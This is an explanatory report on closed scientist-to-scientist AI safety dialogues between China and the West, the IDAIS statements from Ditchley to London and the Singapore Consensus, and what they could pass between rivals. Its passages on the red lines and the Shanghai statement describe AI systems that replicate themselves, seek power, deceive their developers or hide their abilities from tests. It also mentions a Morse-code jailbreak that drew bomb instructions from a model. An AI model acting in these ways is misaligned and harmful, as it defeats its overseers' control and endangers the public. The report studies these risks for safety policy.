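# Scientist-to-scientist dialogues on AI safety between rival states

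## What are these dialogues, and what could they pass from one side to the other?

Scientist-to-scientist dialogues on AI safety are closed meetings in which researchers from rival states, above all China and the United States, discuss the dangers of advanced AI and look for a response they can jointly recommend. The two main series are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), with five sessions since October 2023, and the scientific exchanges that Singapore's government hosted in 2025 and 2026. The participants do not negotiate for their governments and cannot bind them. The visible results are joint statements from IDAIS and, from Singapore, an agreed list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. It is harder to tell whether the participants pass anything else to each other. A researcher might learn how to make a system safer, or only that colleagues on the other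 side are worried too.

### The meetings and the people who run them

Four scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The other two were Stuart Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua. FAR AI, an AI safety non-profit, organised and facilitated the event, according to its own account, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Its partners were Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation.

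The guests came from the United States, Canada, China, Britain and the rest of Europe. Most were computer scientists, and a few were specialists in law and policy. Nineteen people signed the joint statement, four of whom listed Chinese affiliations, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The statement, in English and Chinese, is a short set of warnings and recommendations to governments and AI developers.

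The session is also called IDAIS-Oxford, and sources disagree about its date and place. The organisers' website gives 31 October, the day the statement came out, but that day's press release puts the meeting "earlier this month". Some press accounts, including Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, place it at Bletchley Park, which in fact hosted the British government's AI Safety Summit shortly afterwards.

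Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the Ditchley session, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs IDAIS. The forum started in 2023 as a project under FAR AI's legal and financial umbrella. FAR AI announced in May 2025 that the separation was complete, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). FAR AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the forum's board. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* covers the first four sessions, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

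| Date | Meeting and place | Host | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | IDAIS-Oxford, Ditchley Park | FAR AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Joint statement calling for global action on AI safety |
| 10–11 March 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing, Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, then part of FAR AI | Consensus statement on red lines |
| 5–8 September 2024 | IDAIS-Venice, Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Consensus statement on AI safety as a global public good |
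| 26 April 2025 | First International Scientific Exchange, Singapore | Government of Singapore | Singapore Consensus, published 8 May 2025 |
| 22–25 July 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Consensus statement on deception and human control |
| April 2026 | IDAIS-London | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | London Declaration on cyberattacks and biological misuse |
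| 18–19 May 2026 | Second International Scientific Exchange, Singapore | Government of Singapore | Second edition of the Singapore Consensus, July 2026, with a companion report on AI agents |

The Singapore exchanges are larger. The first drew more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. It met two months after a summit in Paris where the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration (Euronews, 2025). The second edition has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on one side and of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance on the other.

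The two series share much of their leadership. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists all four IDAIS founders on its steering committee, and eight of the committee's fourteen members had signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. Agreement between the IDAIS texts and the Singapore list is therefore weaker evidence of a broad consensus than it looks.

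### Why scientists can meet when officials will not

Diplomats classify these meetings by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. Track II talks are between private experts only, who may have close contacts in government but speak in a personal capacity, according to *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). In Track 1.5 talks, officials attend unofficially alongside the experts.

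IDAIS is a Track II series, but its participants presented their finished statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and their Venice statement to a group of policymakers. The Singapore exchanges are closer to Track 1.5. A government runs them, and the 2026 contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes and of the EU's AI Office, all in their individual capacities. Two of the listed contributors come from a think tank under China's industry ministry, and none come from a US government agency.

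Track I talks on AI have been rare. American and Chinese officials held one dedicated meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former US official who now directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called it "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute the failure to mismatched delegations, with political officials facing technical ones. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years then passed without official AI talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the dialogue had been established and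 might next meet in about two months. The scientists met five times between the Geneva meeting and that announcement.

Part of the explanation is that a Track II meeting carries little risk for a government. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a Brookings dialogue with Chinese experts, told Hass that governments keep "total deniability" over the results and can adopt an idea or drop it. Serving officials also lack the time for what Edelman called "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies. Confidentiality rules help too. Guest and colleagues recommend that nobody report who said what, and they suggest that participants work on technical questions together and avoid anything resembling a negotiation.

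Private status means different things in China and the United States. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts. These connections may limit what they can say and affect how others interpret it. Guest and colleagues note that Soviet scientists were in a similar position at the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons. But the connections are also useful, because a text that well-connected Chinese scientists feel able to sign is probably one Beijing will tolerate.

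Expert channels on AI are older than IDAIS. Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. One of its products is a shared glossary of AI terms, which China Daily dates to August 2024. A separate Track II dialogue on the digital economy held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). A commentary in China-US Focus complained that most people in such talks have come from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts. IDAIS and Singapore included working AI researchers,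 so it is reasonable to ask whether technique passes between them.

### Why help a rival at all?

Rival states have reason to share safety knowledge even without goodwill, because one country's accidents can harm the other. Software that escapes its operators' control can do damage anywhere it can connect. Lim and Kok recount that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's precautions, and the victim could as easily have been a foreign company. A country therefore gains by helping a rival's laboratories contain their systems if doing so would spare it such an attack.

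Models also cross borders. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone can run a copy, and nobody can recall the weights. Users can remove most safeguards fairly easily. The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that such open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability measured. Americans therefore have a stake in how carefully Chinese companies filter dangerous material out of their training data, and vice versa.

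Another danger is that governments may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. In the volume by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argues that the two may become harder to tell apart as AI systems grow more autonomous and opaque. A malfunction could then start a crisis even if it did little harm.

One worry about these dialogues is that help with safety could also help a rival get ahead. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, accept that a leading country may rationally give away a safety technique, such as a method that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval. But sharing must lower the overall risk, and it must not reveal sensitive commercial or security information. Suspicion makes the second condition hard to meet. On 8 September 2026 three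 US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their own models on the output of American ones. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Such disputes give an American laboratory reason to hesitate before explaining even a safety technique in detail.

### Four things a meeting can carry

A meeting's value depends on what participants take away from it, which can be a method, a protocol, a research agenda or a statement of concern.

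A method is a procedure that the recipient can use: a training technique, a test, a dataset, code or engineering know-how. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a well-known example, people compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Another is Inspect, the British AI Safety Institute's software for running tests on models. A competent laboratory that receives either can do something it could not do before, whatever its rival does next. Methods are also the source of capability spillover, which is a gain in a system's general power from work meant to make it safer. Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as their example.

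A protocol is an agreed way of doing something. For incident reporting, two countries would agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to report, and who tells whom. In September 2026 the United States proposed to China a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, though Bessent did not describe how it would work. Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols among the safer things for rivals to develop together, since the two sides would mostly be writing down what both already know. But a protocol does little unless both sides follow it when an incident occurs. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

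A research agenda lists problems that deserve work but does not solve them. The Singapore Consensus, for example, includes among its 2026 priorities evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide what it can do. A laboratory that reads this learns where experts think effort should go, and a funder may move money accordingly.

In a statement of concern, the signatories say that a danger is real and that someone should act. The Ditchley signatories, for example, wrote that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". That sentence is useful as information about the people who signed it, not for building anything, and it matters most to a reader who had assumed that the other side did not care.

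Actual documents mix these kinds. The IDAIS texts combine statements of concern with recommendations, some of which sketch a protocol. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus contains more on method, because it collects practices that companies already use to manage AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

### Know-how that does not fit on paper

A published method may leave out part of what people need to use it, because some of that is often tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody can fully write down and that people learn by working with those who have it. A paper on RLHF sets out the training procedure but conveys much less of what a practised team knows about briefing the people who compare answers, or about noticing early that a model has learned to flatter them. Some safety devices depend little on tacit knowledge. In the early 1960s the United States shared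 with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Scientists could explain an equally simple AI technique in an afternoon, but a technique that rests on long practice requires months of working side by side, and no IDAIS session has lasted more than four days.

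Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between coordination and collaboration, though they note that scholars do not agree on the terms. They use "coordination" when parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals independently and in parallel, "collaboration" when parties pursue shared goals jointly, and "cooperation" to cover both. Their example of coordination is the ministerial statement from the 2024 Seoul summit, in which 27 countries and the EU affirmed a common intent without undertaking any joint work. Their example of collaboration is the American and British AI safety institutes testing models together.

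By this measure, the scientists collaborate on a text in which they ask others to coordinate. This is enough to convey a statement of concern or a research agenda, which each side can act on at home, or a method that can be written down completely. Tacit knowledge passes only through longer, closer collaboration on experiments and code.

The organisers had their own reasons to keep technical detail out of the discussions. Guest, Aird and Heide, who helped run the dialogues, published a guide for organisers on 31 October 2023, the same day as the Ditchley statement. They warned that a safety meeting might spread insights about building more powerful systems, and that institutions fearing this might not let their people attend. They suggested that organisers consider guidelines against sharing technical specifics and keep discussion on conceptual issues. The guide is general advice and does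 not prove that IDAIS adopted such a rule. But an organiser who follows it gives up much of the chance to pass on methods in order to get scientists to attend.

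## What did the International Dialogues on AI Safety agree, from Ditchley to London?

Each of the five IDAIS sessions ended in a joint statement. The signatories agreed on a set of dangers, many actions that governments and AI developers should take to address them, and a few problems that need research, but none of the statements contains a method that a laboratory could use. Their requests became more technical between 2023 and 2026, but by the London session they no longer asked for a fixed share of research spending or for outright bans on certain AI abilities.

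### How a session runs

The convenors invite a small group of scientists and governance specialists, who talk in private for two to four days. More than 20 people met at Ditchley from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR, the research institute that Ya-Qin Zhang founded.

The participants write their statements quickly. In Beijing they spent the first day comparing research agendas and possible regulations, and ended it by agreeing on a statement. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Venice group drafted its statement in the first half of the meeting, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, who joined for the second half, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety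 Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

As is usual in Track II talks, people sign as individuals, and not everyone signs. Tsinghua AIR reports that only some of the participants at Ditchley signed. The published lists give each signatory's job title, which can make a statement look more official than it is. They also include the organisers' staff. Five of the 33 signatories IDAIS lists for Venice worked for the Safe AI Forum or FAR AI.

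The English text is the original, and the official Chinese translation that appears with it does not always match. In English, the Ditchley signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese version has the firmer "will". The London statement ends with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, which became hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. These look like translation errors, since neither side had anything to gain from the changes.

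This report's own classification divides the recommendations below into methods, protocols, research agendas and statements of concern. A request counts as a protocol if it names a practice to adopt, such as an audit, even if the signatories leave the details open. General calls for action, money or new institutions count as statements of concern.

### Ditchley: a programme for regulators

The Ditchley scientists warned about misinformation, about terrorists using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and about systems that escape human control. They added that AI could destabilise existing institutions even if it did what its makers intended. The four signatories from Chinese institutions were Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Besides Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Western signatories included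 the computer scientist Dawn Song, the physicist Max Tegmark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

Most of the text, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published in full, concerns domestic regulation. Seven of the requests outline protocols under which governments would register models above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies, monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Governments would also require independent audits and make developers share their risk assessments. Developers would have to satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their systems will not cross certain "red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. The scientists did not specify the threshold or the red lines.

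They also named three research problems: aligning systems with their designers' intent and with social norms, making them robust against attackers and rare failures, and keeping them under human control. These were already the main topics in AI safety research.

The other five requests were general. The scientists wanted governments to rein in reckless competition, create an international coordination process and set up a global network of safety institutes. They also asked for public and private investment in safety, with advances "shared widely". Their most concrete request was that leading developers spend at least one third of their AI research and development budget on safety, and that government agencies fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The signatories did not define safety spending, so a company could have counted its work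 on RLHF, even though that work also improves capabilities.

### Beijing: five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) sets out five red lines, which the signatories described as a non-exhaustive list.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance; creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts | How much human assistance is enough |
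| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | What "unduly" means |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Whether the comparison is with a search engine, a textbook or an expert's help |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
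| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | How often is "consistently" |

The replication, cyberattack and deception lines forbid an ability, even if the system never uses it. They are strict, since a model that could break into a bank but always refused would arguably have crossed the line. They are also easier to enforce, because a developer can test for an ability before release. The power-seeking line concerns a system's behaviour, which may not be apparent until the system is in use.

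The other four red lines depend on the one against deception. Developers run tests to find out whether a model can replicate itself or design a weapon, and those tests are worthless if the model can hide its abilities.

The list of red lines counts here as one request and belongs with the statements of concern, because it names outcomes to prevent but gives no way to tell whether one has happened. The signatories knew such a test was missing, so they asked for research to turn the red lines into working tests, and for investment in red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and automated evaluation. These two requests form the research agenda.

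Three other requests outline protocols. Governments would register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability. They would align their rules internationally, and a country could sell AI on global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

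The remaining calls are for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, for one third of AI research budgets to go to safety, as at Ditchley, and for a stronger international network of safety researchers, built through visiting-researcher programmes, conferences and workshops. Of the requests in the five statements, visiting-researcher programmes are best suited to passing on tacit knowledge.

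The Chinese presence was much larger than at Ditchley. By IDAIS's list, 13 of the 25 signatories came from Chinese institutions. They included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who directs an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, came from companies that build large models. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined Bengio, Russell, Song and Hadfield on the Western side.

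### Venice: machinery to enforce the lines

The Venice meeting in September 2024 dealt with enforcement. Just over 30 people signed its statement, about a dozen of them from Chinese institutions. Two signatories, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, worked for competing developers. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed. The Berggruen Institute co-hosted the meeting, and its magazine, Noema, called the result the group's most substantive consensus so far.

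IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets out three proposals. Under one, an emergency preparedness plan, each state would have an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and these authorities would meet in a new international body. They would commit to register models and disclose information about them, report incidents, set tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response) and write contingency plans. The body could later press states to comply by making market access conditional on common standards.

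Under the safety assurance framework, experts set an early-warning threshold, a level of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it must submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. A state could also require experts to approve the safety case before training continues or the model goes on sale. Monitoring continues after release, and automatic checks shut the model down if it runs in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

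This framework is closer to a finished protocol than anything else in the five statements, but it depended on science that did not yet exist. The signatories wrote that testing gives only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model" and that nobody had yet developed the science to control advanced systems. So even willing developers could not have written a convincing safety case for such a system in 2024.

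The third proposal was for independent research on safety and verification. Verification methods would let a government check a developer's claims without seeing its secrets, and perhaps one day check another government's claims. The scientists mentioned independent audits, software that keeps audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted researchers from several countries to collaborate, in Bucknall and colleagues' sense of the word, by developing and stress-testing these tools together so that all sides would trust them.

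The statement sketches eight protocols, covering registration and disclosure, incident reporting, tripwires, contingency plans, early-warning thresholds, safety cases, audits, and monitoring after release. Its research agenda consists of verification and basic safety research. It also makes eight general requests. It asks states to set up national authorities and the international body, fund their AI safety institutes, work towards a regime that prevents catastrophic models, recognise each other's frameworks, and treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities. It also calls for global research funds and for engineers to have a duty to protect the public like that of doctors.

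### Shanghai: deception as a present fact

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists turned to deception and loss of control. The Beijing red line had treated deception as something to prevent, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they gave examples and case studies. Their statement does not establish whether any system had crossed the Beijing line, which forbids only consistent deception about the other four red lines.

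IDAIS summarises the requests under three headings. The scientists asked states to require developers to assure the safety of advanced models through rigorous evaluations, red teaming and monitoring before and after release. These three protocol sketches repeat much of the Venice framework in simpler form. The scientists also called for "global verifiable red lines" and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The word "verifiable" is new and addresses the main weakness of the Beijing list. Finally, they set out a difficult research agenda by asking for work on systems that are safe by design, meaning that developers build in safety from the start.

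The organisers' list of signatories includes Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Bowman, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Fu Ying and Xue Lan. It also includes Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, calls the text the "Shanghai Consensus", which is separate from the Singapore Consensus.

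At a conference in Shanghai just after the session, Hinton suggested that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. Countries could share written methods this way, but little tacit knowledge.

### London: attackers who use AI

The London session, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt with people using AI to carry out attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement in Chinese and English. All four IDAIS founders signed it, according to Tsinghua University. There appears to have been no session since.

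The signatories expected non-state actors "with minimal capacity" to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wrote that frontier systems could already finish coding work in hours that takes expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. AI capabilities in biology were advancing more slowly. In two years, frontier systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the laboratory. By mid-2025, the systems could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work.

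These findings come close to describing a breach of the scientists' earlier red lines. In Beijing they had written that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In London they wrote that some frontier systems can carry out offensive cyber operations that once took specialists weeks. Whether these systems have crossed the line depends on how much a human attacker still has to do. The London signatories did not discuss this question or use the term "red line". They proposed ways to delay and restrict access to dangerous abilities, which suggests that they no longer expected to prevent such abilities from emerging.

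Seven of their requests sketch protocols:

- Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and would write them into a legal compact.
- Vetted defenders would get early access to a new model so that they could fix the flaws it finds.
- Developers would verify users' identities and monitor for misuse of the models most capable of cyberattack.
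- Governments and companies would share signs of AI-enabled attacks, including across borders.
- Only validated users could reach the most dangerous biological capabilities and data.
- Authorities would oversee models in tiers, like those for laboratories that handle pathogens, and would test the riskiest ones early.
- Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen what their customers ask for.

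The research agenda's two items are sustained research to strengthen safeguards and pre-training data filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous biological knowledge from the text a model learns from. The signatories recommended filtering for open-weight models as a way to slow the spread of dangerous knowledge, not as a lasting solution. They also asked developers and researchers to "release open-source implementations" of the filters. Of all the requests in the five texts, this one comes closest to asking someone to share a method. Chinese and American laboratories could download each other's code without ever meeting.

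The eight general calls include stronger protection for critical infrastructure and a long-term effort to make digital systems resilient. The scientists also called for better biological defences, tougher safeguards in AI models and an exchange of best practice between companies. They asked all states to recognise a common threat and commit to preventing it. The last two calls are for domestic capacity to evaluate frontier models, one covering cyberattack and the other biological misuse.

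The signatories gave the United States and China, by name, "a particular responsibility for coordination". The first three statements named no countries. That coordination might be limited and stop short of collaboration, because the signatories asked for each leading jurisdiction to build its own capacity to test models. The Chinese translation reinforces this with *zizhu*, a word that suggests self-reliance. Separate testing appeals to rivals because a good test of whether a model can build a weapon contains information about building the weapon, but each side would have to work out the tests on its own.

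### The requests by kind

| Statement | Method | Protocol | Research agenda | Statement of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, 2023 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Venice, 2024 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| London, 2026 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 0 | 28 | 10 | 27 |

The Shanghai figures are probably too low because they come from the organisers' summary, which is shorter than the statement. Another reader might split or group the requests differently, but would probably still find nothing to put in the method column. The London text names techniques such as data filtering and translating old code into safer programming languages, but doesn't explain how to carry them out.

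All 28 protocols are sketches, and an official who wanted to adopt one would still have most of the work to do. Scientists from both countries have recommended incident tracking or reporting at two sessions without defining an incident, and capability thresholds at four sessions without giving a figure.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Each statement described a nearer danger than the last, partly because the subject changed. At Ditchley the scientists expected an existential risk "in the coming decades", and in Beijing "within our lifetimes". In Venice they wrote that catastrophic risks could arrive at any time. The Shanghai statement concerns behaviour that AI systems already show. The London statement includes a one-year forecast, but it is about people with hacking tools. The signatories still placed loss of control among the "risks ahead", so the forecast does not show that they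 expected it any sooner.

Human attackers are also an easier subject for two rival governments, since neither defends terrorists or criminal gangs. The London signatories limited their text to non-state actors, which the Chinese version defines as people acting without a government's authorisation. This keeps state hacking, which the two governments have accused each other of for years, out of the discussion.

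The scientists addressed mainly governments throughout, but their requests to developers became more detailed over time. At Ditchley they asked companies to submit to audits, share information and spend more on safety. In London they gave separate advice to companies that keep their models closed and to those that release the weights, including the kind of safeguard each should use.

The funding requests became vaguer over time. Ditchley and Beijing both included the one-third target. In Venice the scientists asked for research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research, and in London they called for "sustained investment" without giving a number. The one-third target may have been unrealistic, but it was the only request that an outsider could have checked against a company's accounts.

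The scientists also asked for less joint work over time. In Beijing they wanted researchers to visit each other's laboratories, and in Venice they wanted international teams to build verification tools. In London they asked the leading AI powers to share warnings of attacks and coordinate on DNA screening, while each tested its own models at home. The London proposals would not require researchers on the two sides to run experiments together.

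## What does the Singapore Consensus contain, and how was it written?

The Singapore Consensus is written for researchers and their funders, whereas the IDAIS statements were addressed mainly to governments. The 2025 edition is almost entirely a research agenda. The 2026 edition comes with a companion report on managing AI agents. That report contains more usable procedure than any IDAIS statement, though most of it comes from documents that companies and governments had already published.

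### How more than 100 people came to agree

Singapore's government wanted the first exchange, on 26 April 2025, to show that agreement existed. Max Tegmark of MIT, who helped plan it, told Euronews that the Paris summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". One aim of the text, according to the conference's web page, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, is to "demonstrate substantial consensus". An organiser with that aim will look for wording that nobody objects to, so the word "consensus" in the title is weaker evidence of agreement than it might seem.

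The participants worked from a draft that a planning committee of eight had written before the meeting, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Tegmark, as well as Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, the only two members from Chinese institutions. The draft took its structure from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks that Bengio chairs and that 33 governments backed. It also drew on 13 other sources, including research priorities from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British AI Safety Institute.

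Every participant received the draft. Participants commented in writing and in person, the writers revised the text several times, and Singapore published it 12 days after the meeting. The Singapore Consensus aims to capture "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". It describes no vote, no threshold for agreement and no procedure for recording dissent. Participants are listed as contributors, which is a weaker commitment than signing an IDAIS statement because it shows that someone took part, but not that they endorse every item.

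The choice of subject also made agreement easier. The Singapore Consensus leaves out research on AI policy, where Chinese and American participants would have had more to argue about. It includes a glossary but doesn't claim that its definitions are better than others. People can also agree that a question needs research while disagreeing about the answer. On loss of control, the Singapore Consensus quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider it implausible within the next several years and others consider it likely. It treats this disagreement as a reason for more research, which people on both sides could accept without changing their minds.

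### What the 2025 edition asks researchers to do

The 2025 edition divides the field into three areas. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. Development means building systems that do what their makers intend, and checking that they do. Control covers monitoring systems after deployment and intervening when they misbehave.

Risk assessment is difficult partly because tests can be unreliable. A test may reward skill at taking tests, its results may not hold outside the laboratory, or it may fail to capture abstract properties such as a tendency to deceive. Testers sometimes miss simple failures as well. They learned only after one system's release that it would give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. The Singapore Consensus calls for measurements precise and repeatable enough to compare one system with another. Without them, each laboratory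 would interpret the capability thresholds that the IDAIS scientists keep recommending differently.

Another problem is how to let outsiders test a model without letting them steal it. Ideally, the contributors say, testing would be "double-blind": the evaluator couldn't reach the model's weights, and the developer couldn't learn which tests the evaluator runs. A developer that knew the tests could train its model to pass them. The contributors say this is possible, but researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test needs, and engineers still have to build the infrastructure. It would be especially useful between rivals, since neither would have to reveal its weights or its tests.

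The development area includes research on making open-weight models resist users who try to remove their safeguards. In 2025 the best defences often failed after a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The Singapore Consensus suggests changing how developers first train their models, or teaching models harmless falsehoods about dangerous topics. It cites papers on both approaches but does not explain how to carry them out.

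### What rivals have reason to share

Both editions mark certain topics as "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that competitors can share to their own benefit. The case for sharing, which largely follows Bucknall and colleagues, is that harm from AI crosses borders and some safety knowledge gives its owner little competitive advantage. The contributors add that an accident in one place can damage public trust everywhere. They compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about accidents.

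The comparison with aircraft manufacturers is weaker than it looks, because both manufacturers answer to regulators who can ground their aircraft. American and Chinese AI developers have no regulator in common, and their governments may treat the kind of fault an airline would report as a state secret.

The 2025 edition lists risk thresholds, incident records and lessons about which risk-management practices fail as information countries could share. It also suggests that a country might warn others if it found that a new system could help criminals anywhere, but cautions that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive. The corresponding passage in the 2026 edition calls better tests of dangerous abilities a shared global interest but omits the caution about sensitive methods, which makes sharing sound easier than it is.

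The 2026 edition adds four topics:

- filters for dangerous material in training data
- ways of managing the risks of open-weight models
- hardware that can prove what a chip is running without exposing its owner's secrets
- standards for how AI agents identify themselves and communicate

Most of the topics in the two editions are protocols or information. The filters are the clearest example of a method, and the contributors give a good reason for sharing them: they are easy to pass on, and no developer gains from having the material they remove in its data. The IDAIS scientists had called in London for open-source filters a month before the second Singapore exchange.

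### Who took part

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large American developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Chinese universities and institutes | Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of AI, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Fudan, Zhejiang University, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
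| Committee members from these Chinese institutions | 2 of 8 | 4 of 14 |

The arrival of Chinese companies is the most important change. In 2025 the American developers exchanged views with Chinese academics, who could say little first-hand about how a large Chinese company tests its products. However, nobody from DeepSeek or Tencent appears in either edition, and American officials have been almost absent. In 2025 the only contributor from any level of American government worked for New York City.

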